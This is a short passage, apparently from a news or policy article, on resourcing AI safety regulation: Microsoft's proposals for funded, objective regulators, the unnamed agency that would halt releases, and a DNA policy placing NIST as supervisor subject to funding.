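A workable duty also needs money and expertise. Smith accepts that agencies may be slow, lack skilled staff or come under the influence of the companies they oversee, and proposes more public investment, objective regulators and judicial review. But Microsoft has not named the agency that should have the power to halt releases, according to *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026). The DNA policy names NIST as its main technical supervisor, but makes the agency's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of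 Stanford University, who welcomes the policy, is not certain the money will arrive.
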